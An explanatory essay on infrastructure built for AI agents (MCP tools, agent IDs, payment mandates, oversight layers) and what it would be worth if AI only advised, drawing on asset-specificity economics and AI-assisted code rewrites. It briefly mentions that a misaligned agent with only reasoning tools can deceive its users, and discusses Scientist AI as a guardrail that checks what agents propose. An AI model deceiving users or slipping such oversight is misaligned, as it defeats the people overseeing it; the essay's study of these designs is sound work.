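# Infrastructure built for AI agents, and what it is worth to an AI that only advises

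## What has been built for AI that acts, and what advice-only AI is

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions in an outside environment, such as sending an email, editing a file or buying goods. A chatbot interacts only with the person typing to it, while an agent interacts directly with a booking site, a bank or another company's software. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction and argues that agents will need "agent infrastructure", much as online shopping needed secure web connections. The term means technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with the world. The paper compares them to traffic lights, which make driving safer by changing the road rather than training the driver.

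Companies are spending money on four types of asset for such agents. Interfaces let an AI call another firm's software directly. Identity and permission systems show whom an agent acts for and limit what it may do. Payment systems let an agent spend someone else's money. Workflows are a company's own work processes, which managers redesign so that staff hand whole tasks to agents and check the results. A workflow is hardly a technical system in Chan and colleagues' sense, but a company that rebuilds its purchasing around agents is betting that AI will do the task itself, just as a company that builds a payment system for them is.

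Some researchers want advice-only AI, which answers, explains and predicts while people carry out whatever follows. If that became the normal kind of AI, some of the investment in infrastructure for agents could stop being useful. How much depends on what each asset does in an ordinary piece of work.

### One errand, run twice

Suppose an office is running low on printer paper. The manager has told an agent to always keep at least ten boxes in the cupboard and to spend no more than $400 on any one order.

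The agent reads the stock sheet, finds six boxes left, and looks up prices at a supplier. It does so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes an MCP server as a lightweight program that gives AI agents access to a data source, a service or a browser in a standard form. Each server packages one or more tools, which are functions the agent can call. This supplier's server has one tool that searches the catalogue and another that places an order.

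Before the supplier ships anything, it needs to know who is responsible for the order, because an agent is not a legal person and cannot owe money. A system can solve this through what Chan and colleagues call identity binding. It authenticates a person or company, then links that identity to the agent or its actions, roughly as a license plate links a car to a driver. An agent ID can include this link and other facts, such as certificates showing which tools the agent can access.

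Software then checks that the office has allowed this agent to buy from this supplier and that the total is under $400. If the total is above the limit, the manager gets a request to approve or refuse the order through an oversight layer, as Chan and colleagues call it. The agent then pays by presenting a mandate, a signed record of what the manager has authorized it to buy. If it has ordered the wrong size of paper, a rollback mechanism can cancel the purchase. The office has also changed its routine. Nobody signs off every order any more, and the manager reviews the week's purchases on Friday afternoon.

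When the manager uses an advice-only AI for the same errand, she asks it what to order, and it recommends twelve boxes from a second supplier. This supplier charges a little more than the first but is more likely to deliver before the end of the week. The manager then opens the supplier's website, logs in, fills the basket and pays with the company card.

This second run doesn't use the supplier's ordering tool for agents, the agent's ID, its spending permission, the mandate or the rollback mechanism. Older systems suited to people do the same jobs: a checkout page, a staff login, a card limit and a returns desk. The Friday review is also unnecessary, because the manager has already seen every order while placing it.

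### The loose sense and the strict sense

The tool that searches the supplier's catalogue is missing from that list. Whether the second run uses the tool depends on what "only advises" means.

Stein's study of 177,436 public MCP tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 sorts them by their direct effect. Perception tools fetch and read data, such as available seats on Ticketmaster. Reasoning tools help analyse a problem, such as a biomedical question. Action tools change something outside the AI, for example by editing a file, sending a message or transferring cryptocurrency. Advice-only AI in the loose sense may use perception and reasoning tools, but not action tools. In the strict sense it uses no tools, so its information about the task comes only from its training or the question. An office manager using a strictly advice-only AI has to copy the stock count and both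 price lists into the question by hand.

Advice-only AI in the loose sense still uses more of the infrastructure than it may seem at first. For example, many offices buy at negotiated prices that are behind a login. An AI that reads those prices needs proof of whom it is reading for and read-only permission.

| Piece of infrastructure | Agent | Advice-only AI, loose sense | Advice-only AI, strict sense |
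|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue search for AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordering tool for AI | Yes | No | No |
| Proof of whom the AI acts for | Yes | Only to read private data | No |
| Permission check on the AI | For reading and spending | For reading | No |
| Payment mandate | Yes | No | No |
| Rollback of the AI's order | If the order is wrong | No | No |
| Routine of reviewing orders afterwards | Yes | No | No |

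Neither sense depends on how long the AI can work alone. Stein treats autonomy as something developers configure, separate from the tools a system can reach, so an AI with only reading tools could still spend an hour comparing suppliers without input from the manager. Stein would call such a system an agent with limited direct impact; here it counts as advice-only, because a person has to carry out every change. An AI that "changes nothing" can still have influence. Stein notes that a misaligned agent with only reasoning tools can still deceive its users, and a manager who follows bad advice will fill the cupboard with the wrong paper, as a bad agent would.

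*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a detailed design for AI that does not act, as a safer course than building ever more capable agents. It has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect and weights each one by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. An inference machine then takes a question X, with its context, and a candidate answer Y, and estimates the probability of Y given X by averaging over the weighted theories. In the errand example, X might hold two quotations and a delivery history, Y might be "the second supplier delivers by Friday", and the output might be 0.9. The paper divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI has intelligence but no goals to pursue, and its affordances are limited to computing probabilities.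 Bengio and colleagues want it to speed up science, help researchers build more capable AI safely, and serve as a guardrail that checks what agents propose to do. They also concede that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and having outside software carry out the answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, 2026) offers formal safety guarantees, but notes that they concern the predictor itself and do not prevent its use as part of an agentic system.

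As designed, the inference machine is close to the strict sense. It keeps no memory between questions and returns only probabilities, so a person or another system must fetch the prices. A company could add reading tools to produce a system that fits the loose sense. Adding ordering tools as well would make that system an agent again, even if the component inside were still called an inference machine.

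### What an asset is worth when its use changes

The mandate system might still be worth something even though the second run bypasses a payment mandate. Judging its worth requires a few terms from economics.

A complementary asset is something a technology needs around it to be worth using, as a computer needs software. The economist David Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, sorts such assets by who depends on whom:

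- A generic asset has no special tie to the technology. A factory that makes running shoes can use general equipment for nearly everything except the molds for the soles.
- A specialized asset involves dependence in one direction. Trucks and container ships come near to this: container shipping needs trucks more than trucks need containers, because a truck converts to a flatbed at low cost.
- A cospecialized asset involves dependence in both directions. Mazda's rotary engine needed repair shops of its own, and those shops needed the rotary engine.

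The truck example shows that dependence is largely a matter of how much conversion costs. Economists measure it as asset specificity, the value an asset loses when its owner moves it to its next best use. *Asset Specificity* (Snyder, 2024) gives the everyday example of the iPhone's connector plug, which did not fit Android phones. Cash is at the opposite extreme because it is equally useful for any purpose.

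What remains after the move is the salvage value. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, work through the case of a printing press whose owner prints for a publisher at $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500, which leaves $4,000. Elsewhere the press would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. As a share of its present value, the salvage value is

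salvage share = value in next best use ÷ value in present use = 1,000 ÷ 4,000 = 25%.

Klein and colleagues then add a second publisher, willing to pay up to $3,500 for the press where it stands. That leaves $2,000 after running costs, and the share doubles to 50%. The press is unchanged, so the increase comes entirely from having another customer available. What the owner paid for the press does not affect the calculation.

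Both features carry over to agent infrastructure. A supplier's ordering interface may have cost a great deal to build, but its salvage share depends on who else would use it if agents stopped using it. The next best user doesn't have to be an AI. Ordinary purchasing software might call the same interface, or the supplier might run its own website on it.

A stranded asset is one that loses most of its value early because the use it was built for has disappeared, as canals did when railways came. Caldecott, in *Introduction to Special Issue*, collects several competing definitions. The International Energy Agency defines stranded assets as investments that stop earning a return before the end of their expected economic life. Caldecott's own definition is broader and covers "unanticipated or premature write-downs, devaluations, or conversion to liabilities". Timing matters in all of these definitions,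 so an interface that a company planned to replace in two years is not stranded if agents fall out of favor in three.

Intangible assets, which include software and know-how, appear to be worth little outside their present use. *Intangible Asset Specificity* (Payne-Mann and Sloan, 2026) examines the estimates that American companies file in bankruptcy of what their assets would bring in a liquidation. Plant and equipment recover 35% of book value in the average industry. Earlier work had put the figure for intangibles at 25%, but Payne-Mann and Sloan put it at less than 3%. The earlier calculation counted the proceeds from intangibles that companies developed in-house but left out most of the development spending, which accounting rules generally keep off the balance sheet.

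Although most agent infrastructure is intangible, I think it would be a serious mistake to read 3% as its salvage share without considering what a liquidation is.

In a liquidation the assets go to a new owner, so the bankruptcy figures do not cover a supplier that keeps its ordering interface and opens it to customers' staff. They do show how little a company should expect from selling such an asset to someone else.

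### Dependence in two directions

For each asset there are two questions. The first is how much of its value the asset would lose if AI only advised, in either the loose or the strict sense, and people placed the orders. The second is whether an agent could run the errand tolerably well without the asset.

How much agents need infrastructure built for them is less clear than the first run of the errand suggests. Chan and colleagues expect agent infrastructure to become as indispensable to agents as basic protocols are to the internet. Yet their own example of an agent is OpenAI's Operator, which can buy goods through a web browser, and they point out that a service with a user login already ties an agent's actions to the user's account. An agent that can shop on the ordinary website has less need of a special ordering tool. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*,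 describes technologies that reach their full value only after others are developed. Factories, for example, got the full benefit of electricity only once there were electric motors to attach to the machines. Agents might likewise manage with websites and staff logins but do far more with systems designed for them.

Together the two answers place an asset in Teece's scheme. If the ordering tool is useless without agents but agents can get by on the website, the tool is specialized, and the risk falls on the supplier that built it. If agents also cannot do without the tool, it is cospecialized, like Mazda's repair shops. If ordinary software uses the tool just as well and agents have other ways to order, it is generic, and its owner would lose little from a turn to advice-only AI. The owner's potential loss therefore depends on how much the asset relies on agents, while the head start that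 past spending gives agents over advice-only AI depends partly on how much they rely on the asset.

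## The view that these assets pay only when AI acts

On the bleakest view for its owners, agent infrastructure depends so heavily on agents that a turn to advice-only AI would leave most of it idle. The argument runs as follows:

1. Agents are worth more with this infrastructure than without it.
2. The infrastructure earns its return when AI completes tasks.
3. An advice-only AI completes no tasks.
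4. So an advice-only AI would arrive without complementary assets, and the assets built for agents would lose their use.

Each premise has some support, but none of the writers who supply it draws the conclusion in step 4.

The first premise comes mainly from Chan and colleagues, who expect infrastructure to be crucial to getting the benefits of agents. Some items on their list depend almost entirely on agents for their value. An AI that makes no agreements has no use for a commitment device, which is a mechanism, such as an escrow payment, that holds a party to a promise. Chan and colleagues think these devices will be most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements.

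*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them. In Sytsma's simulations, the Agent World economy grows faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year between 2025 and 2045, with a median of 2.6. Much of that gap follows from the set-up, in which the size of the human population limits growth only in Tool World. Sytsma also assumes that developers have made the agents safe. The gap comes from the supply of AI labor, so it is a reason to want agents but not evidence that they need their own payment systems or ordering interfaces.

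The second premise comes from a model of agent platforms by the economist Chupeng Xie. The third is close to a definition. Teece's theory of complementary assets underlies the whole argument.

### What Teece's theory covers

Teece published the theory in a 1986 paper, which he later revised as *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*. The theory is about who profits from an invention. Teece argues that if rivals can easily copy the invention, most of the profit may go to whoever controls the complementary assets that are hard to obtain.

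His main case is the CAT scanner. The British company EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973, but hospitals needed more training and servicing than EMI could provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had the support staff. They developed competing scanners, and by the eighth year EMI had left the business.

EMI's scanner was a good technology without the services that make it usable, and an advice-only AI could look similar. But hospitals went on buying CAT scanners from other companies, so the case shows how an inventor can lose the profits from a successful technology. It doesn't explain why a technology fails to spread. Teece acknowledged this limit in 2018, when he wrote that the original paper had "ducked" the question of why inventions so often fail to reach the market or succeed there.

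His later paper comes closer to step 4. He writes that many products never get developed without complementary technologies. In the late nineteenth century, American electricity supply was stuck between alternating and direct current, each with its own defects, until rotary converters allowed alternating current to pull ahead. But in the same paper he describes the complement in such cases as having lower-value uses of its own, which fits badly with the claim that agent infrastructure would have no use without agents.

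In a harsher passage on licensing in the earlier paper, Teece writes that when an inventor and a licensee need specialized assets, one or both must make irreversible investments, which are "valueless" if the relationship breaks down. He is describing two firms that fall out, but a supplier whose customers all stopped using agents would be in a similar position if nobody else wanted its ordering interface.

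The two halves of step 4 are also in tension. *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* applies the distinction between generic and specialized assets to technologies that make existing firms' skills obsolete. Its hypothesis is that an established industry does worse if the new technology can reach the market through generic assets, and better if the technology needs specialized ones. If advice-only AI gets by with websites, staff logins and company cards, firms that sell agent infrastructure lose business, but the AI has the complements it needs. If it needs what those firms own, they keep a customer. Both halves can be true only if advice-only AI needs specialized assets that don't yet exist, and nothing in the paper errand suggested that it does.

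### Xie's model: direct value and ecosystem value

Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, studies platforms that host agents from outside developers, connect them to customers and combine them into workflows. Each developer chooses how much to invest in its agent, for instance by building connections to suppliers or testing how it handles unusual orders. If developer i invests eᵢ, the platform's gross value is

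Y = F(e₁) + … + F(eₙ) + G(e₁ + … + eₙ).

F is direct value, the revenue from calls to a developer's own agent. G is ecosystem value, which arises because a better agent lets the platform complete more tasks that use several agents. For example, a payment agent may earn little in fees but let purchasing and booking agents finish their work.

Xie derives G by counting completed tasks. Each type of workflow contributes the number of requests for it, multiplied by the value of completing one and the probability of completion. If a workflow succeeds only when every part does, that probability is the product of the parts' success rates.

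The office's paper order might use three agents. One chooses the supplier, another proves whom the order is for, and the last one pays. If each succeeds 90% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance of a completed order is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

Now the payment developer improves its agent to 99%:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.802.

With 1,000 requests a month, each worth $50 when completed, the improvement raises the monthly total from $36,450 to about $40,100. If the other two agents worked only half the time, the same improvement would raise the completion rate from 0.225 to about 0.248, a gain less than a third as large. Xie calls this a productive spillover because investment in one agent makes investment in the others more worthwhile, even if no new customer arrives.

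Taking the payment part away gives

0.9 × 0.9 × 0 = 0.

Every success rate in Xie's model lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the paper doesn't consider a rate of zero. Xie comes closest to the argument about advice-only AI when describing how a payment-and-identity agent turns several agents that "only recommend actions" into a workflow that completes a purchase. By the same reasoning, removing that agent should leave only recommendations.

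Even then, the zero applies only to this workflow's contribution to ecosystem value. An office might still pay for a good comparison of suppliers, and that revenue belongs to F. Premise 2 is therefore stronger than the model's result, because a tool that only reads a catalogue can earn money from a search that ends without a sale. The premise fits much better for a payment system that charges a fee on each purchase. The model is also purely theoretical. Xie chose its numerical values for illustration and did not estimate them from any real platform.

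### When a person does the last part

The zero chance of a completed order also depends on nobody stepping in. In the second run of the errand, the manager paid for the paper herself. If she succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of a completed order returns to 0.729, and the office loses only her time.

Suppose the manager needs six minutes per order and her time costs $40 an hour, or $4 per order. The three agents produced an expected $36.45 per order. If the manager makes the payment herself, that falls to $32.45, a loss of 11%.

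The manager may well do better than 90%. Xie's multiplication resembles the economist Michael Kremer's older O-ring model, in which a weak link lowers the value of the whole effort, as EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this model to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When machines take over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest, and good work by the machines raises the value of doing the remaining tasks well. A manager who no longer compares price lists has more time to check the quantity and the delivery address. If she succeeded 98% of the time, the chance of a completed order would be 79.4%, which would make up most of the $4.

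For small tasks, however, the manager's time can outweigh the return. If a completed order is worth only $3, three agents produce an expected $2.19, while the manager still spends $4 of her time. She won't bother, so the value falls to zero, as in the multiplication. On these figures, an order must be worth about $5.50 to break even. The argument is therefore right about work that is worth less than a person's attention, such as thousands of tiny purchases or constant small adjustments to stock. Agents could make such work worth doing for the first time, and infrastructure that serves it would have no human customers to fall back on.

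The manager's six minutes may also understate the time lost. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a fixed sequence of required steps. When AI performs several steps in a row, a worker checks only the final output, and the AI tries again until that output passes. The worker's expected time is the time for one check divided by the product of the steps' success rates. A manual step between AI steps splits the chain, so the worker has to check the AI's output before that step as well as at the end.

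Their example has three steps, which take 25, 6 and 8 units of time by hand. AI succeeds at them with probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9, and checking its output takes 25, 3.5 and 4 units. If AI does all three steps, the worker spends

4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 15.6 units.

Demirer and colleagues don't consider a rule that AI may only advise, but their figures show what one would cost. Suppose the last step is an action, so a person must do it. AI can still chain the first two, and the total becomes

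3.5 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3) + 8 ≈ 20.3 units.

If the action comes in the middle, the chain breaks in two. The cheapest arrangement is then to do the first two steps by hand and leave only the third to AI:

25 + 6 + 4 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 35.4 units.

So reserving a step that takes six units by hand can add nearly twenty units to the job. The increase depends heavily on where the action falls. Ordering printer paper has its one action at the end, so reserving it adds relatively little. A purchasing department must place an order, record the delivery and release the payment, with checking and comparing in between, and an advice-only AI would have to stop at each of those actions.

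There is some evidence that firms already use AI in this way. Demirer and colleagues compared similar steps in different workflows and found that AI was more likely to perform a step when it also performed the neighboring ones. Rules that reserve actions for people could therefore reduce the use of AI in the surrounding steps too. If so, limiting AI to advice adds more time than the simple errand suggests, though the department still gets its goods.

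### Tied to a platform or tied to acting

Xie's main concern is a different risk to the same assets. Once a developer has built an agent on one platform, the platform can raise its fees or send the agent fewer tasks. Economists call this hold-up, and developers who expect it invest less.

In the basic version of the model a developer keeps a return r on each unit of investment, and the cost of investing rises with the square of the amount. The best choice is

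e = r ÷ c,

where c sets how steeply the cost rises. The return r depends on how much of its record a developer can take to a rival platform, such as its task history, reputation and workflow settings. With Xie's illustrative numbers, r is 0.8 if the developer can take none of the record and 2.8 if it can take everything allowed, and c is 4. Investment is then 0.2 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. The right to leave makes developers willing to build more than three times as much.

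That right would not protect them from a turn to advice-only AI. A developer with an ordering agent on one platform can escape a fee increase by moving to another. But if customers everywhere start placing their own orders, the agent will have no more work on the second platform than on the first. Conversely, an agent that only compares suppliers might depend completely on one platform for its reputation and customers, yet lose nothing when AI stops placing orders. So an asset that Xie calls "platform-specific" does not necessarily depend on AI acting.

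The investment rule still applies in one respect, because a developer's choice depends on the return it expects to keep, whatever threatens that return. If developers thought a shift to advice-only AI was likely, they would build fewer assets that only agents can use. Fewer would then be stranded, so losses would be large only if the shift were unexpected.

### Lock-in and the internet's routing protocol

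Agent infrastructure might also outlast its usefulness. Chan and colleagues warn that lock-in could keep users on insecure or harmful infrastructure even when a better option exists, because switching is too difficult. A company that leaves a shared protocol loses traffic from everyone still on it, and the benefits of a replacement may come only after enough others have moved.

Their example is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which internet networks use to tell one another which addresses they can reach. Any network can claim to have a route to any other, and BGP has no way to verify the claim. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally sent out routing information that took the site down worldwide. Chan and colleagues note that networks have still been slow to adopt a version that allows verification.

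The repair has since gone further than that account suggests. An organization publishes a signed record of which network may announce its addresses, and other networks can check announcements against it (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025, *ru-RPKI-ready*). By early 2026 such records covered around 60% of routes (Gorman, 2026, *Routing Security Update*). Change can also come quickly when many networks move together. Kentik, a network monitoring company, reports that China created records for the vast majority of its routes within weeks.

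Other parts of the repair have barely begun. The signed records cover only where a route starts. A newer type of record lists a network's authorized providers, which helps others detect a false path, but it covers only about 0.5% of networks, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). Networks have kept BGP throughout and added checks on top of it.

BGP is good evidence that a flawed standard can survive for decades because everyone else uses it. If companies settle on an insecure way for agents to prove their identity, they may be stuck with it for as long as they use agents. But networks always needed to exchange routes, and BGP was competing with better ways to do the same job. An office that switches to advice-only AI no longer has an agent that needs a payment mandate. BGP's history therefore gives little reason to think that users would stay with a shared protocol they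 no longer needed, though a firm deciding whether to switch also faces other costs.

Lock-in could still affect that office through its suppliers. The manager can finish the errand only because the supplier keeps a website where people can log in and pay. If most customers ordered through agents, a supplier might close its checkout page to save money, much as some banks have closed branches. Her chance of completing the last part would then fall toward zero, and Xie's multiplication would fully apply to her.

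## The view that most of the investment would survive or be cheap to replace

A supplier that had closed its checkout page could reopen it. Its product database, stock records and contract with a card processor would still exist, so a programmer would have to rebuild little more than the page. An optimist could argue that the same is true of agent infrastructure in general, because little of the spending on it depends on agents, companies replace software every few years anyway, and AI has made it cheap to rebuild whatever is missing.

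### A thin layer on older standards

The supplier's ordering tool is a small program in front of a much larger system. When the agent calls it, the request travels over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. MCP requests use JSON-RPC, an older format for calling functions in another program. To enter the office's account, the agent can use OAuth, the standard that lets people give one app access to their account on another without sharing a password. The supplier's order system then reserves the stock and prints a shipping label, as it does for any customer. Card networks are also extending their existing payment systems to agents.

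In Teece's terms, almost everything behind the ordering tool is generic. Suppose the whole order system is worth $1 million to the supplier, and the layer for agents contributes $50,000 of that. If agents disappeared and the layer had no other use, the supplier would lose

50,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 5%

of the system's value. It could also replace the layer cheaply, because developers now have AI help them write many new MCP servers.

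This reasoning applies much better to the supplier than to a start-up that sells only agent IDs. The start-up has no warehouse or website to fall back on, so the thin layer is its whole business. Losses could therefore be small in total and still ruin the firms that specialize in agents.

Some agent infrastructure also has no adequate older system underneath it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that banks designed their payment systems around identity checks on people, batch settlement and minimum amounts. If huge numbers of agents traded constantly, those systems would be too slow and too expensive for tiny payments. With a fixed fee of 30 cents, for example, an agent buying a one-cent price quotation would pay thirty times its price in fees. The paper therefore recommends that investors look at payment systems that use stablecoins (digital tokens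 pegged to a currency) and smart contracts (programs that release money when set conditions are met).

A payment system of this kind is much more than a thin layer, and it would lose most of its customers if agents disappeared. It might keep those who buy proprietary data in small units. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to make such purchases, and an advice-only AI that reads the data would create the same demand if the company running it paid for the data.

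### How long business software lasts

The shorter an asset's remaining life, the less value is lost if it is stranded, and accounting policies give software a short life. UC Davis' *Accounting for Software* sets a useful life of three years for software that costs up to $5 million and seven years for more expensive software. Harvard University's *Financial Management of Property, Plant and Equipment* sets four years for software, compared with seven for office furniture and 45 for the shell of a research building.

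Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on agent systems and writes each one off evenly over four years. The systems still on its books cost $400,000 in total, and on average half of that has yet to be written off, so the most it could write down is $200,000. If it learned two years in advance that it would give up agents, and bought no more systems, only $50,000 would be left to write down when it did.

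That calculation assumes steady spending. Agent infrastructure is new, and companies that buy more of it each year have younger systems on average. If spending doubled every year, about 70% of the cost would still be on the books instead of half.

Accounting lives are also just conventions for spreading a cost, and software can stay in use much longer. Harvard's policy requires staff to keep assets on the register for as long as they remain in use, whatever their book value. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* describes old code as the main headache of many board members in government and finance, and cites a job advertisement in which Microsoft aims to replace a billion lines of C and C++ by 2030. An agent system that a company has fully written off might still have ten useful years ahead of it. If the company lost the use of that system, its accounts would not show the loss.

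Companies can also replace their programs without replacing the protocols those programs share. A supplier might rewrite its MCP server three times while MCP stayed the same, just as BGP has outlasted many generations of routers. The short life of software is a good reason to expect modest write-downs at individual companies, but it is weak evidence of how long a shared way of doing business will last.

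### Labor and coordination in the cost of switching

A company might willingly give up software that is still useful if switching were cheap. Catalini and colleagues ask how much of the cost of switching is labor and how much comes from needing other people to switch too.

The labor includes transferring old records, updating recurring payments, changing settings and notifying business partners. Catalini and colleagues call this work measurable because it has clear tests of success, such as whether a payment went through. An agent can match the fields in an old database to those in a new one, test the connections, and run both systems side by side until the new one is stable. Catalini and colleagues expect this part of the cost to fall toward zero.

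Coordination is much harder to automate. A user can copy a list of contacts to a new social network, but the contacts may not follow. Anyone can also copy Bitcoin's code, yet the copies have stayed minor because people still treat the original ledger as the real one.

Even where a company can switch on its own, mistakes may be expensive. In the paper's payroll example, agents make it easier to change providers, but the old provider keeps some advantage from its record of tax filings, its controls and its responsibility for errors.

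The office that wants to stop using agents can restore staff logins and export the order history with its own labor, but it would have to work with others to persuade suppliers to keep a page where people can log in. Cheap software may help here too, because a supplier could afford to maintain both an ordering tool and a checkout page. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Shopify is replacing the shared code of its mobile apps with two separate versions. Companies used to avoid such duplication because of the cost.

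Catalini and colleagues offer a theory and a forecast, but they don't measure how far switching costs have fallen. Two large rewrites from 2026 give some idea of how much the cost of labor has changed.

### Two rewrites

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, his program for running JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. He first spent about three hours with Anthropic's AI, Claude, working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and then tested the method on three of the 1,448 files.

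Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. None of the first full draft worked. The compiler later reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies fixed in parallel. They then worked through Bun's tests until every one passed. Those tests contain more than a million checks. They are written in TypeScript, so they applied equally to the old and new versions. Sumner counts 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed.

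GitHub's rewrite bears more directly on stranded assets because the software it replaced was agent infrastructure. The Copilot runtime manages an agent's sessions, tools, MCP servers and model calls, as Jovanović (2026) explains in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the work, moved the runtime from TypeScript to Rust one component at a time. The migration took 128 pull requests, or proposed code changes, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), and the team kept releasing new versions throughout.

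| | Bun, according to Sumner | Copilot runtime, according to Engineer's Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About three and a half months |
| AI bill | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Main engineer | Watched the agents for most of the 11 days | About three weeks of his time |
| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

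Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. The software company Sentry's 2021 conversion of 95,000 lines from JavaScript to TypeScript suggests why. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, it took around ten engineers a year and a half and cost an estimated $2–4 million. *The Pulse* assumes that an engineer costs $300,000 a year. At that rate, the three engineers in Sumner's estimate would cost $900,000 for the year, so the AI bill for Bun was about 18% of the cost of doing the work by hand.

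The real saving was smaller, because neither AI bill covers everything. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) observes that Sumner's figure seems to leave out the servers that ran the tests. Jovanović notes that at GitHub, Toub's teammates built the connections to other software and reviewed the changes. Lockwood also found that by July 27 Bun had gone 11 weeks without a numbered release. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the result. But Anthropic's coding tool had been running on the Rust version since June, which is good evidence that the rewrite worked.

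Both projects also had an unusually clear target. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing program serves as the specification, although agents tend to miss behavior that nobody wrote down. Designing something new is harder because people may disagree about what counts as finished. Switching to advice-only AI would involve both kinds of work. The supplier could keep its order system unchanged, but someone would have to design screens where people check and approve the AI's recommendations.

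*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it "dangerously naive" to expect a few engineers with AI to modernize millions of lines of code within months. Microsoft's advertisement had set a target of a million lines per engineer per month, and Sumner's port went faster than that. But his agents could use a million checks to determine when they had finished, and a company with few tests for its purchasing system couldn't expect the same pace.

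Neither rewrite is evidence that coordination has become easier. Sumner deliberately kept Bun's behavior the same, and he writes that "barely anyone noticed" when Anthropic's tool switched to the new version. Each company controlled the code it replaced and didn't need thousands of others to change how they did business at the same time.

### If agents did the cheap rewriting

These projects relied on agents, so it is circular to use them to reassure a company that might give agents up. Claude edited Bun's files, ran the compiler, read the errors and tried again. Stein counts editing a file as an action, so an advice-only AI could not have done this work itself. A company that gave up agents would have a lot of software to replace and might no longer have the cheapest way to replace it.

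One reply is that agents could do the migration before their owners retire them. They could rebuild checkout pages, export order histories and connect the new approval screens. With a few years' notice this seems practical, and the old systems would have lost much of their remaining value by then. But a government might ban agents suddenly after an accident, and it might be reluctant to let systems it no longer trusted rewrite the country's payment software.

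The code would still need upkeep after the migration. Bun's developers now test its parsers around the clock with automatically generated inputs. Claude proposes fixes for the bugs this testing finds, and people review them. Without agents, people would have to write those fixes themselves, in code they might not know well. Jovanović points out that no human read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new runtime. Sumner is less worried about Bun, because its Rust code follows the old Zig code so closely that anyone who understood one can understand the other.

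The other reply is that code is text, and an advice-only AI can write text. A person would save each piece of code, run the compiler and the tests, and paste any errors into the next question. The Bun figures allow a rough estimate of what that would cost. Doing the port by hand would have cost about $735,000 more than the AI bill. An engineer paid $300,000 a year costs about $144 an hour, so $735,000 buys roughly 5,100 hours. Sumner's project contained 6,778 commits, or saved sets of changes, which gives

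5,100 × 60 ÷ 6,778 ≈ 45 minutes

of human work per commit before the saving disappears.

If an engineer needed ten minutes per commit, the work would take about 1,130 hours and add $163,000, bringing the total to $328,000. That is a little over a third of the cost of doing the work by hand, but three engineers would need about nine weeks instead of 11 days. This assumes that the AI's suggestions are as good as the agents' work and that ten minutes covers every failed attempt. Even so, a team barred from using agents could keep much of the saving, though it would lose a good deal of the speed.

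Scientist AI returns only probabilities, so people or another system would have to propose the new code. Scientist AI could then estimate the chance that a translated function behaves like the original, which would save time on review.

Companies would be tempted to automate the copying and pasting. A short script could save the AI's code, run the compiler and return the errors, but the AI and the script together would then be an agent, as Bengio and colleagues concede about their own design. A less strict rule might allow such a loop only inside a sealed copy of the code, with a person deciding what leaves it. Sumner already did something similar at the end of his project. Once all the tests had passed, he tried the program himself and then approved the merge into Bun's main code. A company would keep nearly all of the saving under that rule, but if every action tool were banned, its engineers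 would have to paste in error messages for nine weeks.

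## The view that a non-agentic AI would work inside this infrastructure

A company that distrusts its purchasing agent could keep using it but have a non-agentic AI check each order before the agent sends it. On this view, agent infrastructure keeps its value because agents still place orders and make payments, and the non-agentic AI becomes part of the system around them. Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI partly for this job, but most of the other uses they propose don't involve agents.

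### Who acts in each of the three uses

Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI as a research tool, as a guardrail on agents, and as an aid to building safer advanced AI.

As a research tool, Scientist AI would weigh competing theories against the existing data. A second neural network, trained with the help of Scientist AI's probabilities, would propose experiments, favoring those most likely to narrow the theories down. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data. A drug laboratory working this way would need access to databases, some of them private, but it would not use payment mandates or other infrastructure that lets AI act.

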